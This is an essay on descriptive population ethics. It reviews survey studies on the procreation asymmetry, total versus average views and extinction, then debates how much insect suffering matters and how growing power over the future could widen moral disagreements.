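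Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, argues that many of the 75% may still hold the asymmetry. A joyful child might delight its parents and siblings, which would be a reason to have it for their sake. The couple in the story are undecided, perhaps because they fear the child will be ill, and learning that it will be happy removes that fear. Or the child's joy might make up for the ordinary pains of its life without being a reason to create it. A participant who had any of these thoughts would probably have chosen "reason in favour", because the other options were "reason against" and "irrelevant".

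Aaron also points to a later experiment of Spears's in which each participant learned only one fact, the quality of the child's life on a scale from 0 to 10. Even when the quality was 10, no more than about 47% called it a reason to have the child. The gap between 47% and 75% may come from seeing the two facts together, because people who have just said that suffering matters may feel they must say the same about joy to be consistent. The order of the questions had this kind of effect, with 80% saying that both facts mattered when the question about suffering came first, compared with 68% when the question about joy came first. The order mainly affected people who did badly on a short test with trick questions, which psychologists use to measure whether someone checks their first answer.

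In a later experiment, Spears told some participants that everyone except the child would be equally well off either way, which made no difference to their answers. This weakens the explanation about parents and siblings but not Aaron's other two. In *Reply to Aaron*, Spears (2022) accepts that the true share of people who find the asymmetry plausible is almost certainly not a number in his paper. He writes that only some people have the intuition, whether the share is a quarter, a half or three quarters. That modest conclusion is well supported and is enough to show that people start reflecting on this question with different intuitions.

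### Larger populations or happier ones

To compare totalism with averagism, Caviola and colleagues asked 789 people to choose between civilisations that would last for millions of years. One was ten times as large as the other, and everyone in both was equally happy or equally unhappy. All participants then made the same choices between civilisations whose people had neutral lives. They answered on a scale from 1 (strong preference for the smaller civilisation) to 7 (strong preference for the larger), with 4 meaning no preference.

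| Choice | Happy lives | Neutral lives | Unhappy lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 people | 5.12 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 | 3.98 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 | 3.48 | 2.32 |

A strict averagist would have no preference in any of these cases, because the averages are equal. A totalist would always want more happy people and fewer unhappy ones. Participants wanted more happy people when the civilisations were small, but on average they slightly preferred one billion happy people to ten billion. The median participant's ideal size for a happy civilisation was 1.5 million people.

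The Center for Reducing Suffering infers that people care more about preventing huge miserable populations than about creating huge happy ones, and that this difference might keep growing at larger scales. The answers about neutral lives support a more cautious reading. When all lives are neutral, welfare gives no reason to prefer either size, so those answers must come from something else, such as a dislike of crowds. If we subtract them, happiness adds 0.47 points to the preference for the larger civilisation at the smallest scale and 0.23 at the largest, while unhappiness takes away 1.61 and 1.16 points respectively. So suffering matters more to people in this task, but their aversion to large unhappy populations grows no faster with scale than their aversion to large populations in general. The response scale also leaves little room below 2.32 to express a stronger aversion.

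Spears had found a similar mixture in 2017, when participants ranked populations of either 10 billion or "many more" people with bad, good or excellent lives. 46% thought the larger population better if the lives were excellent, but only 35% did if the lives were good. If the lives were bad, 69% thought the smaller population better. Only 12% were indifferent to size throughout, as a pure averagist would be, and at most 35% could have been pure totalists. At least 11% thought that more excellent lives would be an improvement but more good lives would not, as someone with a high critical level would.

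When two groups have the same total happiness, people strongly favour the one with the higher average. Caviola and colleagues offered 825 participants a choice such as 4,000 people at a happiness of 60 or 6,000 people at 40. The average answer was 2.28 on the seven-point scale, well on the side of the smaller, happier group. Only 47% of participants could say that the two groups had the same total. Because of errors like this, the Unjournal's anonymous second reviewer questions whether the answers express moral intuitions at all or are close to random. They can't be entirely random, because the participants who did all the arithmetic correctly showed the same preference.

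The same reviewer objected that the experiments force people into a utilitarian framework, and some of the exclusions support this. In the last experiment, 67 people refused to accept that a life with negative happiness is not worth living, and Caviola and colleagues left them out of the main analysis. Daniel, who believes that a human life has a worth that the person living it can't waive, might have been one of them. The results barely changed when the researchers included everyone, but people with such views still can't express what they value on a happiness scale.

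When totals and averages conflict, people compromise. In an experiment, 461 participants compared 1,000 people at happiness level 100 with a much larger population at a lower level. On average, they preferred 100,000 people at 90, found 100,000 people at 70 about as attractive as the smaller population, and rejected 100,000 people at 50. They even rejected a billion people at 50, although that population's total happiness is 500,000 times as great. They would presumably have liked Parfit's world of lives barely worth living even less.

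The last experiment tested mere addition. Its 482 participants compared 1,000 people at 100 with the same 1,000 people plus another 1,000 at 10, 50 or 90. On average, participants thought that adding people at 10 made the world worse, even though the researchers had described such lives as worth living. Others compared miserable populations, and they tended to think it better to have 1,000 people at −100 and another 1,000 at −90 than to have only the first 1,000. Adding the second group increases total suffering but raises the average. When the same participants were asked in general about adding unhappy people to an even unhappier population, they said on average that it would be bad.

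### Thinking harder about the choice

In these last two experiments, Caviola and colleagues told half of the participants to follow their gut reaction and the other half to "think long and hard". Those told to think gave more weight to totals. For example, on a scale from 1 (a firm preference for the better average) to 7 (a firm preference for the better total), their average answer across the three versions was 3.91 when the added people were happy, compared with 3.33 in the gut-reaction group.

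This doesn't mean that further reflection would turn people into totalists. In at least the first of the two experiments, the question gave the average, but people had to multiply to get the total, so the instruction may only have prompted them to do a sum they would otherwise have skipped. Caviola and colleagues expect that intuition might favour totals if a question made them easier to see. The instruction also accounted for only about 2% of the variance in people's answers.

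People who thought longer did not agree more, either. For questions about adding happy people, the standard deviation was 1.92 with quick answers and 1.90 with slow ones. In the experiment with the larger populations, the slow answers varied more than the quick ones in eight of ten comparisons. Some of that increase may be an artefact, since answers near the end of a scale have less room to vary than answers near the middle. The reflection was also limited, since it was prompted by one sentence on a screen, with no new arguments and nobody to disagree with.

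### Too many people, or none at all

A person can want a smaller population and still think that additional happy lives have value. She may believe that ten billion people would be unhappy because they would exhaust the soil and fight over water, in which case better farming could change her mind. Even a totalist will want fewer people if he believes that most lives contain more suffering than happiness. Anyone who disputes these beliefs is disagreeing largely about facts. Two people disagree about the value of added lives only if they still disagree after accepting the same description of those lives.

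Experimenters try to impose such a description. Caviola and colleagues told participants that the civilisations had several Earth-like planets and no problems with resources or overpopulation, and they excluded anyone who said afterwards that they had assumed otherwise. Several people still mentioned overcrowding in their comments, as participants in Spears's ranking task had. In the experiment with civilisations of different sizes, people's preferences about neutral populations correlated at 0.70 with their preferences about happy ones. Much of the disagreement about how many happy people there should be therefore seems to come from general feelings about size. The same difficulty affects opinions on falling birth rates, because someone may regret the fall only because of its effects on pensions, schools or their own country's influence.

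Human extinction is the extreme case of a small population. In *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2024) ran five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China and found that people want society to spend far more on preventing extinction. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%. In an earlier version of the research, Coleman and Caviola (2023) reported that people would not make prevention the highest priority until the chance reached around 30%.

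These answers don't show whether people value the lives that extinction would prevent, because extinction would also kill everyone alive. Another set of studies, with 2,507 participants in Britain and the United States, separated the two losses. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most thought the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying was greater than the difference between 80% dying and everyone dying.

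For a totalist who expects a long and happy future, the second difference is far greater because it includes everyone who would have lived after a recovery. Most participants evidently weren't thinking this way. Some may have given future lives no weight, but others may have doubted that those lives would be good, or thought only about the victims. More people judged extinction uniquely bad when the researchers described it differently, which suggests that the first answers were not settled views about the value of future people.

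### Camps or mixed intuitions

An average answer of 75% could come from people who all want about 75%, or from a group in which half want 51% and half want 99%. The Unjournal's second reviewer complained that phrases such as "people believe" hide this difference, because the average of many moral positions may be one that nobody holds.

The distribution of answers is clearest in the experiment with equal intensities. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants said either 50% or 51%, giving happiness and suffering practically equal weight. The other participants must have averaged about 67%, a weight of two to one, but their answers varied widely and formed a long tail rather than a second group.

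Pure averagists and totalists are also uncommon. When the added people were at 10 or −10, 40% of participants gave the most strongly averagist answer and 7% gave the most strongly totalist one. At 90 or −90, the figures were 17% and 16%. These percentages aren't an exact count of averagists, because a convinced averagist might choose a milder answer in the second case, where the averages are only five points apart. But a large part of the sample gave answers in between.

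Many participants also contradicted themselves. Among those who considered happy populations, 27% favoured the smaller population in the concrete cases, but then said in general terms that it is good to add people who are happy but less happy than average. Among those who considered unhappy populations, 35% contradicted themselves in the corresponding way.

People's mixtures may still differ. In *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, David Althaus, one of the researchers behind the nine experiments, had proposed a way to check. If people have a stable exchange rate between good and bad things, someone who demands an unusually large amount of happiness in one dilemma should do so in others too, but if the answers are noise, a person's rank in one dilemma shouldn't predict their rank in the next.

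The experiments on totals and averages allow a rough version of this test. The published reliability figures imply that a person's answers to two very similar dilemmas typically had a correlation of about 0.7, so people differed from one another consistently while filling in the questionnaire. But the correlation between the concrete dilemmas and the general question was only 0.31 for happy populations and 0.18 for unhappy ones, so we can predict very little about which principle a person would endorse from how they answered the dilemmas. Background doesn't help much in predicting people's answers either. Women asked for more happy people than men did in the first experiment, 78% against 72%, but the difference was smaller and not statistically significant in the next two.

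## Whether insects count, and how much

Suppose Ruth and Daniel's town must decide whether to spray its parks with insecticide. Ruth objects because the spray would kill millions of insects, while Daniel cares only about the price and the risk to people. They may disagree about whether insects feel pain, or they may agree that insects do and disagree about whether that pain matters.

Any theory that compares populations by their welfare needs a rule for whose welfare to include. Including insects could change the result more than switching from total to average welfare, because about 10¹⁸ insects are alive at any time, more than 100 million for every human.

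### Taking the disagreement apart

If welfare adds up across creatures, we can write the combined weight of all insects, measured in humans, as

W = N × p × w × s

Here N is the number of insects, p is the probability that they are sentient, and w is how intense their experiences are compared with ours, if they are sentient. The last factor, s, is standing, or how much an insect's pain counts compared with an equally intense human pain. Someone who thinks equal pains matter equally sets s at 1, and someone who gives humans extra standing sets it lower.

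The number of insects is a question of fact, and so, on most views, are their sentience and the intensity of their experiences, but their standing is a question of value. The formula leaves out the factual question of whether insects' lives contain more pleasure than pain, which decides whether we should want more insects or fewer. It also leaves out a question of value, which is whether tiny amounts of welfare add up at all, or whether some human goods outweigh any number of them.

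The line between fact and value is less clear for sentience than for numbers. Some philosophers think consciousness is a definite property that a bee either has or lacks. Others think that even with a complete description of the bee's brain, we might still have to decide whether its states resemble our pain closely enough to care about. If the second group is right, people who knew all the science could still disagree about whether bees suffer.

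### Signs of feeling in insects

Insects have nociceptors, nerve cells that respond to damage. But nociceptors can trigger a reflex without any feeling, so researchers look for behaviour that is harder to explain as a reflex.

In a 2022 experiment, Matilda Gibbons and colleagues let bumblebees choose between unheated feeders and feeders heated to a harmful 55°C. The feeders held sugar solutions of different strengths and were marked by colour. Bees avoided the hot feeders when the unheated ones held strong sugar solution, but fed from the hot ones more often as the unheated solution got weaker. Biologists call this a motivational trade-off. Because the bees relied on colours they had learned, the trade-off must have happened in the brain and not just in the nerves that sense heat.

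Gibbons and other colleagues later touched bumblebees on one antenna with a hot probe. For the first two minutes, the bees groomed that antenna more than the other one, and more than bees touched with an unheated probe did. Tending a wound this way suggests that a bee registers where it was harmed and keeps responding after the harm has stopped.

There is also some evidence of pleasure. In another study from 2022, 45 bumblebees could walk straight to their food or turn aside to an area with small wooden balls. They each rolled balls between 1 and 117 times, though they got no reward for it. Another 42 bees learned that a chamber of one colour contained balls and a chamber of another colour was empty. They later preferred the first colour even when neither chamber contained balls.

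In *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch gives particular weight to trade-offs as evidence of sentience. One of his examples is a hermit crab that tolerates a stronger electric shock before leaving a good shell than before leaving a poor one. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, reply that this kind of weighing may not require experience. A chess program weighs the loss of a bishop against control of the board, and people who are standing constantly adjust their balance without being aware of it.

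Other behaviour seems to count against insect pain. In *Ethics and Insecticide*, a conversation between Huemer and the philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein, Huemer mentions insects that go on eating or mating after losing legs or having their abdomens crushed. Adelstein replies that these reports come from a few species in a few laboratories. Insects might also feel a sharp pain when injured but no lasting pain, since lasting pain would be of little use to an animal that lives for days. The antenna experiment is consistent with this, but it doesn't test whether the bees felt anything.

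Adelstein also mentions that insects respond to anaesthetics. Huemer thinks this proves little, because an anaesthetic would switch off the nerves that produce the behaviour whether or not the insect felt anything. The same objection applies to almost any behavioural test. We accept similar evidence from other people because their brains are like ours, and that reason weakens as brains become less like ours.

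### The case for a complex brain

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, a honeybee's about a million, and a fruit fly's about 140,000. Huemer suspects that sentience requires a brain of some minimum size or sophistication, and that insect brains fall below it. In 2019 the biologist Shelley Adamo argued that insects would need extra neurons to feel pain, and that evolution has kept their brains small and energy-efficient. She also noted that engineers can build robots that behave as if they were in pain.

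Several leading theories of consciousness support this doubt, though they don't settle the matter. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its systems. According to higher-order theories, a state is conscious only if the brain also represents itself as being in that state. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong observe that on such theories consciousness depends on connections between many parts of the brain, not on the presence of one region.

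Birch puts more weight on brain regions. Some scientists think the midbrain is enough for basic experience in vertebrates, and adult insects have a structure called the central complex that may do a similar job. Birch therefore counts all adult insects as "sentience candidates", meaning animals with a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers shouldn't ignore. He leaves out larvae, whose central complex is not fully developed. He says this is a judgment call and accepts that another panel of experts could decide differently.

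### What experts and the public think

Philosophers are divided too. The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked which groups have at least some conscious members. About 89% of those who answered accepted or leaned towards including cats, 65% included fish, and 35% included flies.

In April 2024, a group of scientists and philosophers published the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which hundreds of researchers have since signed. It states that there is strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. It adds that it is irresponsible to ignore this possibility in decisions that affect an animal. Someone could sign it whether they put the chance of insect sentience at 5% or 95%. Birch and the American philosopher Jeff Sebo helped to organise the declaration, and people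 who doubt insect sentience had little reason to sign, so the number of signatures doesn't measure expert opinion.

*Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, published by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gives a mean probability of sentience of 47% for bees, 45% for fruit flies and 30% for ants. These estimates are very uncertain. For bees, the middle 90% of the distribution runs from about 4% to about 91%.

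Studies of the public show that beliefs about animal minds explain only part of why people put humans first. In six studies with 2,217 participants, published in 2022, Lucius Caviola and three colleagues asked people to choose between humans and animals. Most favoured the humans even when the animals had equal or greater mental capacities. These people seem to give humans extra moral weight, at least before careful thought.

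This attitude may be partly learned. In two studies from 2021 with 622 participants, almost all adults would save one human rather than 100 dogs or 100 pigs. Children aged 5 to 9 often chose several dogs over one human, and most chose ten pigs over one human. The adults may have learned to see a real difference or may have picked up a prejudice, and we can't tell which from a survey. Someone who would save one human rather than 100 pigs might also answer differently if there were a billion pigs.

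### Estimating how much an insect can feel

Rethink Priorities has also made the best-known attempt to estimate intensity. It defines an animal's welfare range as the difference between the best and worst states the animal can be in at any one time. If a human's welfare can go from −50 to 50 and a chicken's from −5 to 5, the chicken's range is 10% of the human's.

Rethink Priorities assumed that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences affect welfare, and that equal amounts of welfare count equally, which sets standing at 1. It then made its estimates in four steps:

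1. Researchers chose more than 100 traits that might indicate how intensely an animal can feel, such as the ability to stop responding to a cue that no longer brings a reward.
2. They searched the scientific literature for evidence of these traits in 11 farmed species.
3. They combined the results in several models, and adjusted them for the possibility that some animals experience more moments per second than we do.
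4. They reduced each estimate to allow for the chance that the animal isn't sentient.

| Species | Median welfare range (human = 1) | Middle 90% of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005–1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002–0.869 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0–0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0–0.513 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0–0.196 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0–0.073 |

These figures compare intensity at one moment, and a human lives much longer than a chicken, so they don't imply that three chickens are worth one person. Rethink Priorities calls the figures placeholders and says it finds the ranking of bees above salmon implausible. It kept the ranking because it knew of no principled way to change it and suspected its own judgement was biased towards vertebrates.

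One objection is that the models mostly count abilities. According to *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?*, the final medians are close to the percentage of traits an animal has, multiplied by its probability of sentience. For bees, dividing the median of 0.071 by the 47% chance of sentience suggests they have about 15% of the traits. It isn't obvious why an animal with 15% of the traits on a list should feel pain 15% as intensely as we do. The researchers also scored each trait as present or absent, although parental care, for example, is much more elaborate in humans than in chickens. They acknowledge this limitation but don't know how to score such differences without building in a bias towards humans.

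### The dispute over neuron counts

Counting neurons gives much lower figures. A bee has about 1/86,000 as many neurons as a human, so a weight based on neurons alone would be about 1/6,000 of the median in the table. Shriver's *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight* lists several advantages of this measure, including that neurons are countable in principle and that their number correlates to some extent with mental abilities that may matter morally.

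Rethink Priorities' *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn't Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight* concludes that neuron counts should be only one measure among several, because no straightforward evidence shows that they reliably predict the capacities relevant to welfare. Adelstein argues that a person doesn't have more active neurons in severe pain than in mild pain. Huemer finds this unconvincing because he thinks that having more neurons in total might make all of a creature's experiences more vivid, and comparing two moments in one person's life can't test that. *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project* points out that neurons also differ in size, firing rate and number of connections, and that most may have nothing to do with feeling.

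An animal with a larger brain might even need less pain, because a clever animal can work out that a broken leg needs rest, while a simple one may need a strong feeling to make it stop walking. Nobody knows which of these effects is stronger.

The dispute matters less than it seems for insects as a whole. Suppose weight is exactly proportional to the number of neurons, and an average insect has as many as a fruit fly. All insects together then have about 1.4 × 10²³ neurons, and 8 billion humans have about 7 × 10²⁰. Insects outweigh humanity about 200 times over if they are certainly sentient, and still outweigh it unless their chance of sentience is below about 0.5%. Someone who thinks humans matter more in total therefore needs a stronger claim, such as a minimum brain size for sentience or a weight that rises faster than the number of neurons.

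### The insect calculation and its reversal

A well-known calculation starts from numbers that look very cautious. It gives insects a 0.1% chance of being sentient and a weight of 0.1% of a human's if they are. With standing at 1,

10¹⁸ × 0.001 × 0.001 = 10¹²

The result is a trillion human equivalents, about 125 times the number of people alive. The Rethink Priorities median for black soldier flies, which already includes the chance of sentience, gives 1.3 × 10¹⁶, more than a million times the number of people alive.

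Some readers of Adelstein's *Thinking Insect Suffering Is The Biggest Deal In The World* objected that people are bad at choosing small numbers, and pick 1% or 0.1% because it sounds small, not because they have evidence against one in a billion. One commenter argued that if someone's guess implies that insects matter enormously, but they don't believe it, the error is probably in the guess. Another replied that most people have never thought about insect suffering, so their indifference may deserve even less weight than their guess.

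The researcher Carl Shulman found a different problem, which is that the same style of argument can favour humans. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a human matters a billion (10⁹) times as much as an insect. Rounding the human population up to 10 billion,

10¹⁰ × 0.1 × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸

If we give a 10% chance to one human being worth a billion insects, then all humans together are worth 10¹⁸ insects in expectation, which is as many as there are. Many thoughtful people think the true ratio is far above a billion. If we give the same 10% chance to a ratio of 10¹² instead, humans outweigh all insects by a factor of a thousand.

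### The two-envelopes problem

These calculations conflict because the first holds the value of a human fixed and the second holds the value of an insect fixed. Philosophers compare this to a puzzle about two envelopes, one with twice as much money as the other. You pick one and call its contents x. The other seems equally likely to hold 2x or x/2, which averages 1.25x, so swapping seems better. But the same reasoning would have favored swapping if you had picked the other envelope.

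Suppose that Ruth and Daniel both think it equally likely that an insect is worth a thousandth or a billionth of a human, and both think that welfare adds up. Ruth fixes the human at 1. For her, an insect's expected value is

0.5 × 10⁻³ + 0.5 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 0.0005

So all insects together are worth 5 × 10¹⁴ humans, more than 60,000 times living humanity. Daniel fixes the insect at 1. For him, a human's expected value is

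0.5 × 10³ + 0.5 × 10⁹ ≈ 5 × 10⁸

Eight billion humans are then worth 4 × 10¹⁸ insects, which is four times as many as exist. Ruth and Daniel have the same beliefs about the two ratios, but she concludes that insects come first and he concludes that humans do.

The reason is that the average of a ratio isn't the inverse of the average of the inverse ratio. The second possibility adds almost nothing to the total when the human's value is fixed, because insects then hardly matter, but it determines the total when the insect's value is fixed, because humans then matter enormously.

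One possible solution is to hold the value of a human fixed and measure insects against it. We know from experience how bad our own pain is, and learning that the brain had fewer neurons than we thought wouldn't make a headache any less bad. If we are unsure only whether insects have something like this pain, our uncertainty is about insects and gives us no reason to change the human value. This is a good argument when the uncertainty is purely factual. If insects had a 0.1% chance of feeling exactly what we feel and otherwise felt nothing, Ruth's method would be correct.

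The argument is weaker when we are also unsure what makes an experience matter. Shulman thinks it quite possible that a mind's value grows with the amount of computation its pleasures and pains affect, which could differ by a factor of millions between an elephant and a fruit fly. He thinks Rethink Priorities largely settled its conclusion in advance by holding the value of a human fixed and measuring everything against it. Someone who gives even a 1% chance to the theory that big minds matter millions of times more than small ones will get very different answers depending on which mind's value is held fixed.

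Another solution is to take the geometric mean of the ratios, which gives the same answer with either unit. The geometric mean of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁹ is 10⁻⁶, so insects together are again worth a trillion humans. But this method gives an insect no weight if there is any chance that it isn't sentient. Shulman objected that if we compared the mass of humanity with that of one person, using eleven measures of mass per head and one of total mass, the geometric mean would make humanity only about seven times as heavy.

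A third approach is to imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain. This avoids the need for a common unit, but the outcome depends on the bargaining rules. So Ruth and Daniel could agree on how probable each theory is and what it implies, and still want different things because they handle uncertainty differently.

### Sebo's rebugnant conclusion

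For a totalist, large numbers of insects raise the same problem as large numbers of people with lives barely worth living. In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, Sebo (2023) compares a small population of humans with a population of ants so large that it contains more pleasure in total. Classical utilitarianism implies that we should choose the ants, other things being equal. Sebo calls this the rebugnant conclusion, a pun on Parfit's repugnant conclusion.

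Sebo extends the problem to creatures that are very unlikely to be sentient. Nematodes, tiny worms with about 300 neurons, may be so numerous that they have more expected welfare in total than all larger animals, even if their chance of sentience is minute. He calls this problem "Pascal's bugging", after "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a mugger persuades a victim to hand over money by promising an enormous reward that he is very unlikely to deliver.

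There are several ways to resist. Someone can deny that pleasure is all that matters, and perhaps hold, as the philosopher Christine Korsgaard does, that what is good for a human and what is good for an ant aren't comparable. Someone can also reject totalism, or ignore extremely small probabilities. Sebo thinks that utilitarians should accept both conclusions in theory, but he gives reasons why they may not have to act on them soon:

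- We know little about how to give insects good lives. Most species produce huge numbers of young, nearly all of which die early.
- Protecting humanity may be the best way to help other creatures in the long run, because humans can learn to look after them.
- Real choices rarely pit only humans against only insects.

The first two reasons may no longer hold as knowledge improves, and some real choices already affect the balance. Sebo gives the example of climate change, which may lead to a world with more small animals and fewer large ones. The effect of climate change on total welfare could then depend mainly on whether small animals' lives are good or bad.

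A novel by Ned Beauman describes insects whose lives are certainly good. Its "yayflies" eat kelp as larvae and then, as adults, fly for a few hours in unimaginable joy. In *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions* (2025), Schwitzgebel supposes that a farm could produce 100 million of them a day for the cost of keeping one human alive. He gives them a 0.1% chance of sentience and, if they are sentient, one millionth of a human lifetime's pleasure each. Over a human life of 100,000 days, the farm's expected output is

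0.001 × 10⁸ × 10⁵ × 10⁻⁶ = 10,000

human lifetimes of pleasure, compared with one for the human. Schwitzgebel suggests that anyone who finds this absurd should consider whether classical utilitarianism is mistaken.

### Principles that stop short

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that recent books on animal and AI minds contain principles with radical implications but only mild recommendations. Birch, for example, holds that we must take proportionate precautions against causing suffering to any sentience candidate. But he leaves panels of citizens to decide what is proportionate, and these panels would surely favour humans. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a panel with seats in proportion to each species' numbers, chance of sentience and degree of sentience. Assuming an estimated 10¹⁹ insects, a 10% chance that they are sentient and a millionth of a human's degree of sentience,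 insects would have about a hundred representatives for every human one. Such a panel might think it proportionate to demolish London to save the animals that die there each year.

They make a similar complaint about Sebo's later book, *The Moral Circle*. In one chapter title, Sebo tells readers to assume that a being matters if it might matter. Yet for the near future he advises looking for policies that benefit both humans and animals, such as ending factory farming, while still meeting our own needs. They ask why, if insects' interests vastly outweigh ours, he takes it for granted that we should meet our own needs first.

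The complaint is fair about how the books present their conclusions. But a radical principle can lead to a mild recommendation if nobody yet knows how to help insects, and Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong admit that the best arguments may all support moderation.

They agree that if certain common principles are true, humanity deserves far less priority than it gets. One of them is tempted to accept that result, while the other is more inclined to reject or qualify the principles. They know the same science and arguments, and they wrote the essay together, but they differ over whether to trust a general principle or a strong conviction about a particular case. Singer and Scanlon could end up far apart for the same reason.

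### Whether tiny benefits add up

A person can accept that insects feel something and still deny that any number of them could outweigh a human life. Lohmar (2025), in *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species*, examines the most natural argument for this. It seems right to save a life rather than cure any number of mild headaches, perhaps because no number of tiny benefits can outweigh a vastly larger one. On this view, helping insects could never take priority over saving a human life, because the most we can do for each insect is tiny by comparison.

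Lohmar rejects this principle by imagining beings whose capacity for welfare is as far above ours as ours is above an insect's. Saving one of them might do a million times as much good as saving a human. The principle implies that we should save this one being rather than a billion humans, because the good done by saving each human is tiny in comparison. Few people would accept this conclusion, even though it treats humans as the original argument treats insects. People have little to gain from their answer, since no such beings are known to exist.

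This is a strong reply to anyone who relies only on the size of the benefit. But someone, perhaps Daniel, could still hold that human life has a special worth that insects lack and that greater beings wouldn't surpass. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it suspiciously convenient to put the only important threshold just below ourselves, but that doesn't refute the view.

### Adelstein against Huemer and Caplan

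Adelstein thinks insect suffering is by far the worst thing in the world. His arguments with Huemer and with the economist Bryan Caplan have different causes, although they look like the same dispute.

Huemer accepts the repugnant conclusion and doesn't object to adding up small amounts of welfare. In his conversation with Adelstein, he resists the rebugnant conclusion mainly because he doubts that insects are sentient, though he agrees that even a small chance of something so important has to count. If scientists somehow proved that ants suffer, the two would probably agree.

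Caplan objects that, whether or not insects feel pain, a moral argument must be flawed if it implies that building a house is wrong because of the insects it displaces. He also holds that the suffering of creatures with low intelligence is vastly less bad than human suffering.

In *Bryan Caplan Replied To Me On Bugs*, Adelstein answers with a thought experiment in which scientists discover that every square inch of wall is a conscious being in agony. He argues that we should then revise the common-sense view that building houses is fine, because people formed it without knowing about the walls. Likewise, he argues that the surprising part of his view is the factual claim that insects experience most of the world's expected suffering, and that nearly everyone accepts the moral premise that suffering is bad.

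Adelstein also argues that intelligence has nothing to do with how bad pain is. He points out that a headache is bad because it hurts, and that torturing a person with severe mental disabilities is terrible. To correct for our lack of sympathy for insects, he suggests imagining 100 million beings with human bodies and insects' minds, starving and being eaten alive around one ordinary person. He finds it obvious that these beings' interests would matter too. But the example may add its own bias, because a human body leads us to imagine a human mind.

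Caplan replies that Adelstein assumes what he needs to prove. Many people think a human's headache is worse than the painful death of a mouse, and if they are right, intelligence does matter. Adelstein says that he relies on intuitions too, but that Caplan trusts the wrong ones. Each thinks the other has given up a more secure belief for a less secure one. They have argued at length, and neither has changed the other's mind.

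They also disagree about the facts of insects' lives. Adelstein thinks that most insects have bad lives because so many die young, so it is better if fewer exist. He cites a rough estimate that each dollar given to a charity that saves human lives reduces the number of insects alive by about 14,000, because people take over insects' habitats, and he counts this in the charity's favour. Caplan suspects that insects, being fragile, die quickly and spend no more of their lives in misery than humans do. Huemer remarked that he and Adelstein have similar practical views, since both want civilisation to expand. Someone who shared all of Adelstein's values but thought that insects enjoy their lives would want the opposite.

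### If the science were settled

If scientists established that no insect is sentient, most of this disagreement would disappear. Ruth would have no reason to worry about insects for their own sake, and Adelstein would shift attention to other animals.

Suppose instead that they established that all insects are sentient, with experiences a thousandth as intense as ours. At a standing of 1, insects would together count as much as 10¹⁵ humans, or 125,000 times living humanity. If Daniel gave insect welfare a thousandth of the weight of an equal amount of human welfare, he would still give insects 125 times the weight of humanity. He and Ruth would both put insects first, despite differing a thousandfold over standing. Daniel would put humanity first only if he gave insects a standing below about 1/125,000.

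By Adelstein's account, Caplan's view is that extreme, since Caplan would rather save one person from extreme agony than a trillion insects. If the agonies are equally intense, this implies that an insect's standing is less than 10⁻¹² of a person's. Even if insects felt as intensely as we do, 10¹⁸ of them would then count for less than a million people.

Most people's views are probably not this definite. Someone who gives humans priority over insects has probably never considered whether an insect's pain deserves a ten-thousandth or a ten-millionth of the weight of an equal human pain, yet in this example the larger weight puts insects first and the smaller puts humans first. People who adjusted their answers far too little when the intensity of happiness changed are unlikely to have a stable answer here. Their choice might depend on whether they heard the ants example or the house example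 first.

The disagreement that seems most likely to last is between people who think enough insects could count for as much as one human life and people who think no number could. Better science wouldn't force either group to change its mind, and Caplan and Adelstein already argue about cases where the insects' pain is beyond doubt.

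## How power over the future widens differences, and what compromise can recover

Ruth and Daniel's town council decides about drains, schools and the hospital, and the two of them usually vote the same way. In most years the council doesn't have to decide how much an insect's pain counts, so they could agree for decades without learning how differently they would use a galaxy.

People with different purposes all want more health, money and freedom, because these serve almost any purpose. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect this kind of agreement to weaken as people gain wealth and technology. If two people each listed the improvements they want in order of priority, both lists would start with curing the diseases that are easy to cure and ending extreme poverty, and they might match for a long way down. Eventually, the next step towards one person's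 ideal world would rule out the other's.

Moore and the hedonist, for example, would fund the same hospital even though they want different worlds. With enough control over minds, the hedonist might create beings who feel uniform bliss and have hardly any wants. Someone who thinks welfare consists of getting what one wants might find such lives nearly worthless.

A small model shows how power can separate people whose values never change. Suppose that R units of resources are available. The first 100 units pay for health, safety and other things that Ruth and Daniel value equally, and each unit is worth one point to both. Every further unit goes to whatever the person in charge likes best, which is worth one point to that person and nothing to the other. If Daniel is in charge, Ruth's value share, the fraction of her best attainable value that his choice delivers, is

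s = 100 / R, when R is at least 100

Her share is 1 with 100 units, 0.5 with 200, and 0.01 with 10,000. Ruth is no worse off, since she still has her 100 points, but she is missing far more than before. The assumption that Daniel's projects are worth nothing to her is pessimistic. The real loss depends on how much people would value each other's favourite uses of great power.

### When the tails come apart

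A common analogy for this kind of separation comes from statistics. The people who score highest on one measure seldom score highest on a related one, a pattern Lewis (2014) tried to explain in *Why the tails come apart*. For instance, tall men tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest men are not the best players.

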